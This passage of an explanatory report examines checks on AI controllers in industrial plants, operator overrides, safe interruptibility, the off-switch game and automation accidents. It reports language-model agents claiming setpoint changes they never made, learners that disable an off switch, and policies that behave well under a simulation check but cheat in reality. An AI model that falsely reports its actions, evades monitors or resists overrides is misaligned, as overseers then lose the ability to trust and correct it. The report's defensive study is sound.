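| Language model | No further check | Judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules plus simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
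| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

With checks, the first three models reduced the stops from 18 to between 5 and 8. But each had only 7 stops without checks, so nearly all the improvement came from having an agent act at all, often by starting a spare pump.

The rules made a large difference only for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, and blocking bad commands may not be the reason. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model did nothing without the rules but started the spare within 2.5 minutes with them. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record the agent had to fill in and the feedback on rejected attempts may have guided it towards a usable command. This is evidence that the rules improve a weak agent, but it does not show that they would stop a dangerous one.

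The judge increased the smallest model's stops from 13 to 15. The judge and the agent are the same model, so they may make the same mistakes. A judge can also reject a proposal that would have helped.

Checks mattered more when the agent could act repeatedly. In a separate set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes for as long as monitoring detected the fault. The plant stopped 9 times with no check, 11 times with the judge, and 5 or 6 times with each of the other three arrangements. In one scenario, a drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 when there was no agent. The run with the digital twin instead used a lower feed rate and a higher temperature setpoint at the top of the column, which kept enough liquid in the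 drum until the leak ended.

More information did not reliably correct this kind of error. In follow-up tests on selected failures, two models sometimes kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a draining drum even though their prompts included its level and the relevant control loops. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination in the main comparison only once, so these results are descriptive and a difference of one or two stops means little.

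In four of the 20 scenarios, a condenser had lost most of its cooling. The researchers tested a list of single actions in advance and found none that would keep the plant within its limits. The plant was in the same position as a reactor past its point of no return, where the right response is an orderly shutdown or a call for help. The researchers did not test sequences of several actions, so one of those might still have worked.

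### An exact copy and a stopped clock

The digital twin in *OperAItor* was a perfect copy of the simulated plant, including its current faults. In the fouled reactor, this would mean giving the filter the correct cooling capacity. The interlocks also used the plant's true state, so a faulty sensor could feed wrong readings to the ordinary controls but never to the interlocks. The results therefore can't show how much a digital twin helps when its model is wrong, as it usually is in a real plant.

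The simulation also paused while the agent and the check ran, which hid a serious timing problem. When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column failed, the plant without an agent shut down 6.9 minutes later. Mistral 7B with the digital twin averaged 6.75 minutes per decision, and detecting the same fault took up to two minutes in another test. In a running plant, the approved command would probably have arrived after the shutdown. The same model without a check averaged 76 seconds, and GPT-5 nano with the digital twin averaged about two minutes, so both could have acted in time.

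An earlier design by the same researchers, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), hands control to a conservative fallback or a human operator if the agent runs out of attempts. But the reactor's 6.9 minutes under full heating can run out before the agent has used all its attempts, so there should be a time limit as well as a limit on the number of attempts.

### A gate that rejects the correct setpoint

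In the single-author preprint *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) studied the simulated column with 82 state variables. Every five minutes, a language-model agent chose target purities for the top and bottom products. A linear model predictive controller, which uses a simplified model of the plant to plan its commands a short way ahead, then worked to meet those targets. Rosenthal compared this arrangement with the same controller working to fixed targets.

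The agent did better when the column had to reach its targets from a poor starting point under unusual feed conditions. In the worst 5% of runs, its accumulated error began at a little over a third of that of the predictive controller alone. When the column was already on target and only had to resist a change in feed, the agent's error was about ten times larger. Setting new targets can compensate for a simplified model that no longer fits, but the targets mostly need to stay the same when the column is already on target.

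Both figures are for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A second model also did worse at resisting disturbances, but its error was only 1.7 to 2 times larger. It completed 33 of 800 runs of the other task, too few to confirm the advantage. The comparison did not include a more adaptive conventional controller, which might also have narrowed the gap.

Rosenthal then added a safety gate. For each proposal, the gate copied the simulated plant, ran it 30 minutes ahead and checked nine limits, including purity, liquid levels and flows. If the forecast broke a limit, the gate kept the last targets it had accepted. Across 200 runs, it blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals.

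Of those 590 interventions, 534 happened because the required purity of the top product, 0.99, was also a safety limit. The predictive controller tended to settle above that value by less than 0.001, so the forecast exceeded the limit even when the agent proposed exactly the right target. The same thing would happen in the reactor if the recipe called for r = 8, the filter allowed nothing above 8, and the loop settled at 8.001.

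The consequences of the blocks varied:

| Result of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a harmful proposal with the correct target | 318 |
| Replaced the correct target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier target to fall back on | 51 |

The 318 corrections largely overlap with the 534 blocks caused by the misplaced limit. In three of the five test conditions at the normal operating point, the gate rejected 11 of the 12 proposals in every run and held the correct target throughout. The column performed at least as well as it did with the agent alone, but only because the agent no longer had any influence. At another operating point, where the agent had otherwise behaved well, the gate rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs and ended each run immediately.

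Rosenthal recommends placing the target slightly inside the limit, by more than the controller's usual settling error. That should remove most of the unnecessary blocks, but the study did not test it.

### Steps that are safe one at a time

A gate that checks one proposal at a time can also miss a slow drift. The column's agent sometimes responded to a disturbance by moving its target towards the column's current purity, as if the specification had changed. Each early step passed the 30-minute forecast by a comfortable margin, but repeating these steps created the danger.

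With warm feed, the reactor's proportional loop settles 2.5 °C above its setpoint. If the AI controller treats the new temperature as the target and raises the setpoint to r = 2.5, the reactor settles at 5. The controller then sets r = 5, the reactor settles at 7.5, and so on. A gate that rejects any forecast above 14 accepts every step up to r = 10, which brings the reactor to 12.5. The gate prevents a runaway by blocking the next step, but it keeps r = 10, so the reactor stays 12.5 °C too hot.

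In the column, this drift occurred in six of ten runs at one operating point. The gate reduced the error in the worst runs from 11.46 to 0.77, compared with about 0.38 for the predictive controller alone, but it did not bring the column back to its specification within the hour. Adding a sentence to the agent's prompt clarifying that it should hold the specification eliminated the drift in all ten runs. This worked better than the gate for this particular error, but someone first had to discover that the prompt was ambiguous.

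The gate's formal detection rate was 100%, but Rosenthal warns against treating this as a success. The same simulation determined both whether a proposal was unsafe and whether the gate should block it, so the two results could hardly disagree. The early steps of the drift counted as safe. As in *OperAItor*, the gate also had an exact copy of the plant.

### Fixed limits on real equipment

Limits on the setpoint itself don't require a forecast. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tried such limits on a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The plant uses commercial equipment and several research groups run it daily, but it is a test facility, not a production site.

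Language-model agents could change the plant's setpoints only through a separate software safety layer. For each command, the layer checked whether the run allowed changes to that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. It then limited the size of the step, the change per hour, the total change and how often changes could be made. If a command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back and logged the result. It also logged refusals.

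In eight runs, the agent had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly more humid, and it reached the target band every time, within 15 to 21 minutes. In six others, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and it reached the band in four, after about an hour. In one of the two failures, the agent issued no command for three hours. The other ended after the layer refused five commands in a row.

The agents sent 61 commands to the layer, which refused 25.

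| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| The run did not allow that setpoint | 15 |
| The total change would have been too large | 9 |
| The single step was too large | 1 |

These 25 refusals should not be counted as prevented accidents. The researchers had not told the agents which setpoint they could use, so the agents had to learn this by being refused. Eleven of the first 15 refusals concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. In the warming task, the limit on total change also allowed the chamber to warm by only about 0.5 °C, which was enough to enter the target band but less than the 0.6 °C requested.

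The log was also valuable because, in at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. An operator who relied on those messages would have been wrong about the state of the plant. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log should be the official record.

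Fixed limits depend on an assumption about the plant, even though they contain no model. A cap of r = 10 keeps the reactor safe with warm feed, because the temperature settles at 12.5 and the point of no return is 15. If the cooling is also fouled, the point of no return drops to 11. With a setpoint of 10, the reactor then passes that point in about 11 minutes and trips after about 42. An engineer who chose the cap for a clean reactor would need to lower it below 8.5.

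### Learned controllers in production

In 2018 Google announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. An earlier version had only advised operators. Every five minutes, the system used neural networks to choose the actions it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. The local control system checked those actions again before carrying them out, and operators could switch back to conventional rules at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

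In early 2022 the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR used a reinforcement-learning controller to run part of a distillation process for 35 days. It operated valves that people had adjusted by hand. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the controller. Operators in this kind of control room can normally switch a valve back to manual control.

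Both cases show that learned controllers can run real equipment for long periods, but they are weaker evidence about the checks. The announcements came from companies with an interest in the results, and an energy saving doesn't show how often a check rejected a command or whether it was right to do so. The announcements also date from 2018 and 2023, so they can't show whether either controller is still in charge.

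### What each check catches

The table below compares the checks on the same faults in the reactor, with the AI controller starting from r = 0. One check caps r at 10, and another limits its total change to 5 °C per shift. The digital twin uses the measured temperature and the actual feed, assumes clean cooling surfaces, and rejects any command for which it forecasts a value above 14. Runtime monitoring compares the twin's forecast with the measured temperature but doesn't block commands.

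| Fault | Cap of 10 | Total change of 5 | Digital twin | Runtime monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sets r = 22 | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it | No alarm |
| AI keeps moving r to the current temperature during warm feed | Stops it at r = 10 | Stops it at r = 5 | Stops it at r = 10 | No alarm |
| AI sets r = 10 with warm feed and fouled cooling | Allows it | Blocks it | Allows it | Alarm about five minutes too late |
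| AI sets r = 10 with a probe that reads 7 °C too low | Allows it | Blocks it | Allows it | Early alarm: 0.7 °C per minute of unexplained heating |

The limit on total change does best because it is so strict, but it also blocks a legitimate change to r = 8, so an operator would have to approve every switch to the second product. The probe fault can still cause harm under this limit. With r = 5 and a reading 7 °C too low, the real temperature settles at 15.5, which would be past the point of no return if the feed were warm.

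Runtime monitoring detects the probe fault because the reactor heats faster than it should, given the probe's reading. The alarm doesn't identify the cause, though, and without a feed thermometer, warm feed would look much the same.

A language-model judge has no column because nobody can calculate its answers in advance. It might catch the probe fault by reading the maintenance log, which no other check uses. But the plant documents it reads can also mislead it. Vyas and colleagues warn that manipulated text could give a language model false instructions, and that hosted models may change without notice. They advise recording the model version with every decision and replaying past faults after each update. The results for the smallest model in *OperAItor* are another reason not to let a judge's approval replace the other checks.

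A safety instrumented system with its own working probe would still trip the reactor in the cases where the other checks fail.

The most direct remedy for the lost cooling is to measure it. One minute of full cooling from x = 5 brings a clean reactor to 3.4 and a fouled one to 3.8, so a probe that reliably detects changes of a tenth of a degree would show the difference. The engineer could then lower the filter's edge from 20 to 16 before the AI controller operates near it. Each test briefly disturbs the batch, and the plant has to repeat it often enough to keep up with the fouling.

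## Will a learning controller work against its own override?

Limits, filters and simulations restrict what an AI controller can send to the plant, but they don't determine how it responds when an operator overrules it. Suppose the AI controller is running the reactor at r = 8, and the operator lowers r to 3 because a cooling pump sounds rough. Three different mechanisms could undo that change. A controller that is still running may treat the lower temperature as an error and correct it. An adaptive controller may learn a wrong model of the plant while the operator is choosing the commands. A controller that learns from reward may come to favour behaviour that makes interruptions less likely.

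### Correcting the operator's change

The first kind of conflict can occur without learning. If the AI controller writes its chosen setpoint every minute, the operator's r = 3 lasts one minute. The temperature falls from 8 to 7.1, and then the controller sets r back to 8. The controller is working as designed, as was the integral loop that cancelled an operator's extra cooling.

Locking r does not fully solve this if the AI controller can affect the temperature another way. Suppose it also controls a feed preheater that can add up to 0.5 °C per minute. With r locked at 3, the controller turns up the preheater and the reactor settles at 5.5. The screen still shows the operator's setpoint, but the reactor gets only half of the intended cooling.

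A language-model agent may also fail to recognise that someone else made a change. Joo and Kim tested agents on past incidents at their air-handling plant, including a series of setpoint changes made from outside the agent's server. Even with the record of that incident in the prompt, the agents earned only 55% of the points on average. In one live run, an agent reported changes it had never made. It then saw twice that the setpoint had not moved, and blamed the plant. An agent that explained away an operator's change in this way could easily enter its own value again.

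### Learning a wrong model from an override

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation*, a chapter of the textbook *Advanced PID Control* (2006), describes a common design in which one routine fits a model to the plant's inputs and outputs, and another calculates the controller's settings from that model. In the earlier handover example, an AI controller that didn't receive the operator's commands wrongly inferred that the feed had turned colder. The same mistake can also give an adaptive controller the wrong settings.

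Suppose the reactor's controller knows the self-heating but estimates the strength of the cooling, b, in

dx/dt = 0.1x + b·u

The true value of b is 1. At x = 10 the operator switches to manual and applies u = -2, so the temperature falls by 1 °C per minute. The idle controller still outputs a command of -0.5, and its estimator uses that value as if the plant had received it. The only value of b that fits is 4, because 0.1 × 10 + 4 × (-0.5) = -1, so the controller now overestimates the strength of the cooling by a factor of four.

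When the controller regains authority, it sends u = -0.075x, which it calculates will produce the usual effect of -0.3x. That input is only a quarter of what the effect requires and is too weak to offset the self-heating. If the operator hands back control at x = 10, the reactor passes the point of no return 28 minutes later, unless the estimator corrects itself first.

A controller that records the right command can still learn the wrong model of the plant. If the operator holds the reactor at x = 5 with u = -0.5 for an hour, the data fit a plant with twice the self-heating and twice the cooling strength as well as they fit the true one. If the controller is estimating both numbers, measurement noise can push the estimates far from the true values while the temperature stays flat. *Supervised Adaptive Predictive Control Using Dual Models* (Dozal-Mejorada, Thakker and Ydstie, 2007) addresses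 this kind of problem with a second model that lets the controller update only when the data contain relevant new information. In experiments on a heat exchanger, the method suppressed bursting, the sudden swings in output that adaptive controllers can produce.

An operator's actions can also be useful data. *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation* notes that a sequence of manual changes can serve as the input for estimating a model. An operator who moves the cooling up and down reveals more about the reactor than a controller that holds the cooling steady, provided the estimator receives the commands that were actually applied.

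Johnson and Calise (2007) propose a more general remedy in *Adaptive Control System Having Hedge Unit and Related Apparatus and Methods*, a patent owned by Georgia Tech's research corporation. They observe that conventional adaptive controllers tend to adapt to things they should not, such as a limit on their own authority, and can become unstable as a result. Their design calculates how the plant should respond to the controller's intended command and to the command in force, and removes the difference between the two responses from the error that drives learning. In the reactor example, the controller requests -0.5 °C per minute and the operator commands -2. The controller therefore expects the temperature to fall 1.5 °C per minute faster than it requested, and has nothing to learn when this happens. The patent explicitly covers commands from a human operator.

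### Safe interruptibility

A controller with a perfect model may still learn to avoid overrides if they reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted it to keep going out and accept the shutdowns.

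Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's own behaviour. At each step, the probability of taking action a is

θ·I·π_INT(a) + (1 - θ·I)·π(a)

Here π is the learner's own policy, and π_INT is the policy that people impose during an interruption, such as full cooling. I is 1 when someone presses the button and 0 otherwise, though it can also take values in between, and θ is the probability that pressing the button works. A learner is safely interruptible if θ can rise towards 1 while π still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions, whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever policy people impose during them. Such a learner eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

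Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, meets this definition under certain conditions. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

where r here is the reward, γ is the discount on future rewards, and s′ is the next state. The maximum covers every action a′ available in that state. If the operator takes over at s′ and does something else, the formula still uses the best action, so the interruption does not lower the estimate.

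A similar method, Sarsa, moves its estimate towards r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action actually taken. If the operator chose that action, the operator's choice enters the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this matters with a small example, adapted here to the reactor. Suppose normal running earns 0.9 per period, running hot earns 1, and γ is 0.5. The totals are 0.9/(1 - 0.5) = 1.8 for normal running and 2 for running hot. If the operator cuts the hot periods short half the time, running hot is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid it, while Q-learning still values it at 2. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa fixes this by using an action drawn from its own policy in place of the one the operator imposed.

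The proofs require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, which nobody would allow on a real reactor. The button must therefore sometimes fail, so that the learner can keep exploring. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets the probability that the button works to θ = 1 - c/ln(t), where t is the number of steps and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps, which is nearly two years at one step per minute. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows exploration.

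No plant should accept an override that fails by design. A company can avoid the problem by training the controller in simulation and stopping all learning before installation, because overrides then can't change the policy. If the controller has to keep learning on the plant, the override must still work every time, and the company has to do without this particular guarantee.

### Which learners disable the switch

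Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested several learning methods in small simulated worlds. Two of the worlds came from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test problems on a grid. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first takes a detour to disable the off switch. In the other, which represents damage the agent does to itself, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

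| Learning method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (the same change as Safe Sarsa) | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies test variations of a whole policy and keep those that produce the most reward, so they respond to anything that affects total reward, including interruptions. The two methods that left the switch alone also failed to avoid the whisky, because in both worlds something replaces the agent's chosen action and these methods ignore the replacement. In a plant, a controller that ignores overrides for this reason might also ignore that its own commands are wearing out a valve until it sticks.

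A third test is relevant to checks that use a digital twin. The reward was flawed, so cheating earned more than doing the task properly. Before the agent acted in the "real" state, a supervisor simulated its policy and aborted the run if the policy cheated in simulation. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in simulation and cheated in reality. A search for high reward and a way to tell the two states apart were enough to produce this, without any intention to deceive. Q-learning cheated in both states, so the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt consider this arguably preferable because it exposes the flawed reward.

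*AI Safety Gridworlds* also lists the widely used policy-gradient methods among those that need changes to be safely interruptible. Plants with several learning controllers have a further problem. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that interrupting each learner separately may change what all of them learn to do together.

### The off-switch game

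Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from affecting what a learner learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a positive reason to allow them. In its model, the machine aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, propose the action and let the person decide, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

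Suppose the AI controller can heat the reactor to x = 8 but has no record of which product the customer ordered. Heating is worth +10 if the order is for the hotter product and -20 if it isn't, because it would spoil the batch. With a 60% chance that the order is for the hotter product, acting alone has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2. A perfect operator would approve heating only for the hotter product, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

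If the operator makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, deferring is still the best option, with a value of 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 - 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. It stops being the best option when the AI controller is confident enough.

| Chance of the good outcome | Operator | Acting alone | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Perfect | -2 | 6 |
| 60% | Errs 20% of the time | -2 | 3.2 |
| 95% | Perfect | 8.5 | 9.5 |
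| 95% | Errs 20% of the time | 8.5 | 7.4 |

Deferring to a perfect operator is never worse than acting alone. With the operator who errs 20% of the time, the AI controller stops deferring once its confidence exceeds 89%. If the 95% figure is accurate, acting alone gives a better result on average. But if the true chance is 60%, a controller that overconfidently assumes 95% will act alone and average -2, when deferring would average 3.2.

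The flat 20% error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. Under their formula, an operator who wrongly blocks the good action 20% of the time wrongly allows the bad one only about 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, deferring is then worth 7.5, still less than 8.5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, on the grounds that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic.

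The incentive to defer also disappears if the machine models the operator as a source of random stoppages. At 95% confidence, an operator who blocks one action in five regardless of its merits reduces the value from 8.5 to 6.8 and provides no information. A conventional reinforcement-learning controller is close to this case, because it takes its reward as given and treats the operator as part of its surroundings. Making the machine less certain has a drawback too, since an underconfident machine does less useful work. The game also covers only one decision and makes the operator the only source of information. With another source, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself.

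The two approaches can require opposite treatment of the same override. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct, so an interruption reveals nothing about the goal, whereas the off-switch game treats it as evidence about what the person wants. If the operator lowers r because a pump sounds rough, the controller should not learn to avoid r = 8 once the pump is repaired. But if operators keep lowering r because hot batches clog a filter, the reward omits something important, and a controller that ignores the overrides will repeat the mistake. The controller can't distinguish these cases from the numbers alone, so someone has to record the reason for each override.

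### Evidence from real equipment

Controllers that counteract an operator's changes are already a practical problem. The conflict between the pilots and autopilot of China Airlines Flight 140 shows how serious this problem can become, even when the controller is not a learning system.

Control engineers also treat wrong adaptation as a known hazard. *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation* warns that when friction in a valve makes a loop oscillate, practically all tuning devices reduce the controller's gain, which only makes the oscillation slower. In this example, adaptive equipment responds to the wrong cause, though the real cause is a sticky valve rather than an operator. Johnson and Calise describe a design for avoiding wrong adaptation, but not an accident in which an override caused it.

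The evidence that learners avoid interruption is further from industry. Orseau and Armstrong give proofs and a thought experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a mathematical game, and Langlois and Everitt run small simulations. Langlois and Everitt also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. None of these studies shows how likely the behaviour is in a plant, where the AI controller may have no command that affects the override switch.

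A learning controller could influence how often operators override it. If overrides reduce its reward and operators rely on an alarm to decide when to step in, the controller might come to heat the reactor just slowly enough to avoid setting off the alarm. This is good behaviour if the alarm measures the real danger, but if the alarm relies on a probe that reads 7 °C too low, the controller could learn to run the reactor in the dangerous conditions the alarm misses.

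### Keeping an override in force

The most useful single measure is to send every learning part of the AI controller the command that reached the plant, which is also the remedy for estimators. Q-learning's guarantee depends on this too. Langlois and Everitt explain that if a Q-learning controller receives its own request instead, it treats the override as part of the plant's behaviour and learns to account for it.

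Plants can also freeze learning during an override. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) discusses this option for robots with an emergency button. The freeze should outlast the override, because if temperature readings are two minutes old, they still show the effects of the operator's last command two minutes after the handover. But during a long freeze, the controller would miss real changes such as fouling.

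Orseau and Armstrong warn that excluding interrupted episodes from later training is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Suppose the AI controller runs the reactor at x = 14 ten times, and in four of those runs the feed turns warm and the operator steps in. Without those four, the record contains six successful runs and no sign of danger. It is better to keep the interrupted runs and relabel them with the command applied, who sent it and why. Engineers can then use them to improve the plant model and decide separately whether the reward needs to change.

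A separate device that the AI controller cannot alter should choose between the operator's command and the AI's. The AI's account should have no permission to change the mode, alarm limits or override settings. In the off-switch game, this removes the controller's option of acting without approval, so the 95% confident controller can only propose an action. This separation works even if the theories about incentives are wrong, so it is a better foundation than trying to train the controller to defer.

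Finally, the plant can block AI writes for a time after a person writes. The safety layer on Joo and Kim's air-handling plant checks for a recent human write before it accepts a command. No person wrote to the plant during any of the 14 live runs, so the experiment did not test this rule. On the reactor, the block would need to last at least 16 minutes, because the temperature takes that long to come within 0.2 °C of the new setpoint after the operator lowers r from 8 to 3. The block should cover both r and the preheater.

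A timer by itself only postpones the conflict, because the AI controller can write r = 8 again as soon as the timer expires. The operator's value should therefore stay in force until someone releases it, with a reminder on the screen. The block should apply only to the AI controller, so that the fallback controller and the safety instrumented system can still act if the operator's setpoint becomes dangerous.

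## Who should yield when operator and machine disagree?

An operator's setpoint that stays in force until someone releases it protects the plant only if the operator is right. Investigators of three well-known accidents, one at a nuclear power station and two in aviation, reached a different conclusion each time about where the better judgement lay.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

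The emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators had the authority to override them and cut the flow back sharply a few minutes later, and about half the core later melted. They reduced the flow because they believed the system held too much water. Their gauge measured the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, and it read high even though water was being lost elsewhere. Their training had stressed that they must not let that tank fill up. A lamp on the panel had also gone out, which they took to mean that the relief valve was closed, but this showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it.

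The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on. It also criticised the operators' training and procedures. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had cut back the cooling for the same reason, but nobody passed a clear warning to Three Mile Island.

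The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission afterwards required a direct indication of the relief valve's position and a display of how far the cooling water was from boiling. It also told operators of similar reactors not to override automatic safety equipment unless leaving it on would make the plant unsafe. Before reducing emergency cooling, they had to confirm conditions such as a water temperature at least 50 °F (28 °C) below boiling. Operators could still override the equipment, but not on the basis of the pressuriser level alone.

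### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with MCAS, software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor. In both accidents the sensor read far too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down when the aircraft was not close to stalling.

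The pilots formally had final authority. They could reverse MCAS's movement of the tail with switches on the control column, or disconnect the tail's electric motor with two cut-out switches. But MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the column switches. Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The pilots' manuals had not described MCAS, and the crew also faced a stall warning and conflicting speed readings. On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew had met the same fault, used the cut-out switches and landed safely.

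The Ethiopian crew also used the cut-out switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast, and the tail was so far out of position, that they could not move the tail with the hand wheel. The flight data indicate that they reconnected the motor, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted tail movement within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the company's simulator tests had left out the false sensor reading and the several alerts that came with it. Boeing therefore based its assumed response time on an easier problem than the one the crews faced.

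The redesign that US regulators approved in 2020 compares two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than a set amount. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on board both aircraft, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, while the 757's crew followed TCAS. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

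Each crew had authority over its own aircraft. The German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the most important protection against collision. The Tupolev's crew had reason to think the controller could see the whole situation. The controller expected the 757 to stay level because his screen did not show TCAS instructions. He was also covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled a collision warning and the main telephone lines.

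If both crews had followed TCAS, they would have moved apart. If the 757's crew had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below. The collision happened because the two crews followed different authorities. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A later version of TCAS is also better at reversing an instruction when the other aircraft does not comply.

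If a company has two control rooms, and one follows the AI controller while the other overrides it, both can make reasonable choices and still send incompatible commands to equipment they share.

### Hard and soft limits in the cockpit

Airbus and Boeing have traditionally differed on whether a pilot may exceed an aircraft's limits. On the Airbus A320, in service since 1988, computers interpret the pilot's stick movements. In normal operation, their flight-envelope protection prevents a bank of more than 67 degrees, a load above 2.5 times gravity, or an angle steep enough to stall the wing. On Boeing's 777, which also has computerised controls, the control wheel pushes back when the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can bank more steeply.

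Airbus argues mainly that hard limits let pilots react faster. A pilot about to hit a mountain can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers deliver close to the most lift available without a stall. Without that protection, the pilot has to feel for the limit while trying not to cross it. Boeing argues that no designer can foresee every emergency, and that bending the wings is better than hitting the ground. Supporters of Boeing's approach often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered with a load of about five times gravity, well beyond the design limit, and landed the damaged aircraft. Supporters of hard limits reply that protection might have prevented the dive.

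Accidents support both sides. When an A320 landed on the Hudson River in 2009, the NTSB found that stall protection let the captain fly slowly without stalling, although the software weakened his last attempt to raise the nose. In 2008, false readings on a Qantas A330 led its computers to push the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. On Air France Flight 447, in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the computers dropped their stall protection, after which the crew stalled the aircraft. A hard limit is therefore only as dependable as its sensors, and pilots may lose it when they most need it.

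Accident rates can't settle whether the operator or the machine should yield. Airbus's statistics show far fewer fatal losses of control in the newest generation of jets, but that generation includes the Boeing 777 and 787 as well as the Airbus models, so the figures can't separate hard limits from soft ones. Training, routes and maintenance also differ between fleets, and nobody can count the accidents that either design prevented. Fatal accidents are also so rare that chance could explain a large difference between fleets. Suppose two fleets each make 100 million flights and have 5 and 10 fatal accidents. If the designs were equally safe, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

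### Comparing the two possible mistakes

The designer of a plant has to decide in advance how difficult each override should be. One way is to compare the cost of overriding a machine that was right, C_o, with the cost of yielding to a machine that was wrong, C_y. If q is the probability that the operator is right, overriding has the lower expected cost when

q > C_o/(C_o + C_y)

Suppose the AI optimiser would keep the reactor at r = 8, but the operator wants r = 3 because a pump sounds rough. Overriding by mistake loses production worth 1 unit, and yielding by mistake ruins a pump worth 50. The operator should override if the chance that the pump is failing is above 1/51, or about 2%. Now suppose the safety instrumented system is about to trip the reactor, and the operator thinks its probe is wrong. Yielding by mistake spoils a batch worth 20, but overriding by mistake causes a runaway that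 costs 10,000. The operator would need to be 99.8% sure that the probe is wrong before overriding.

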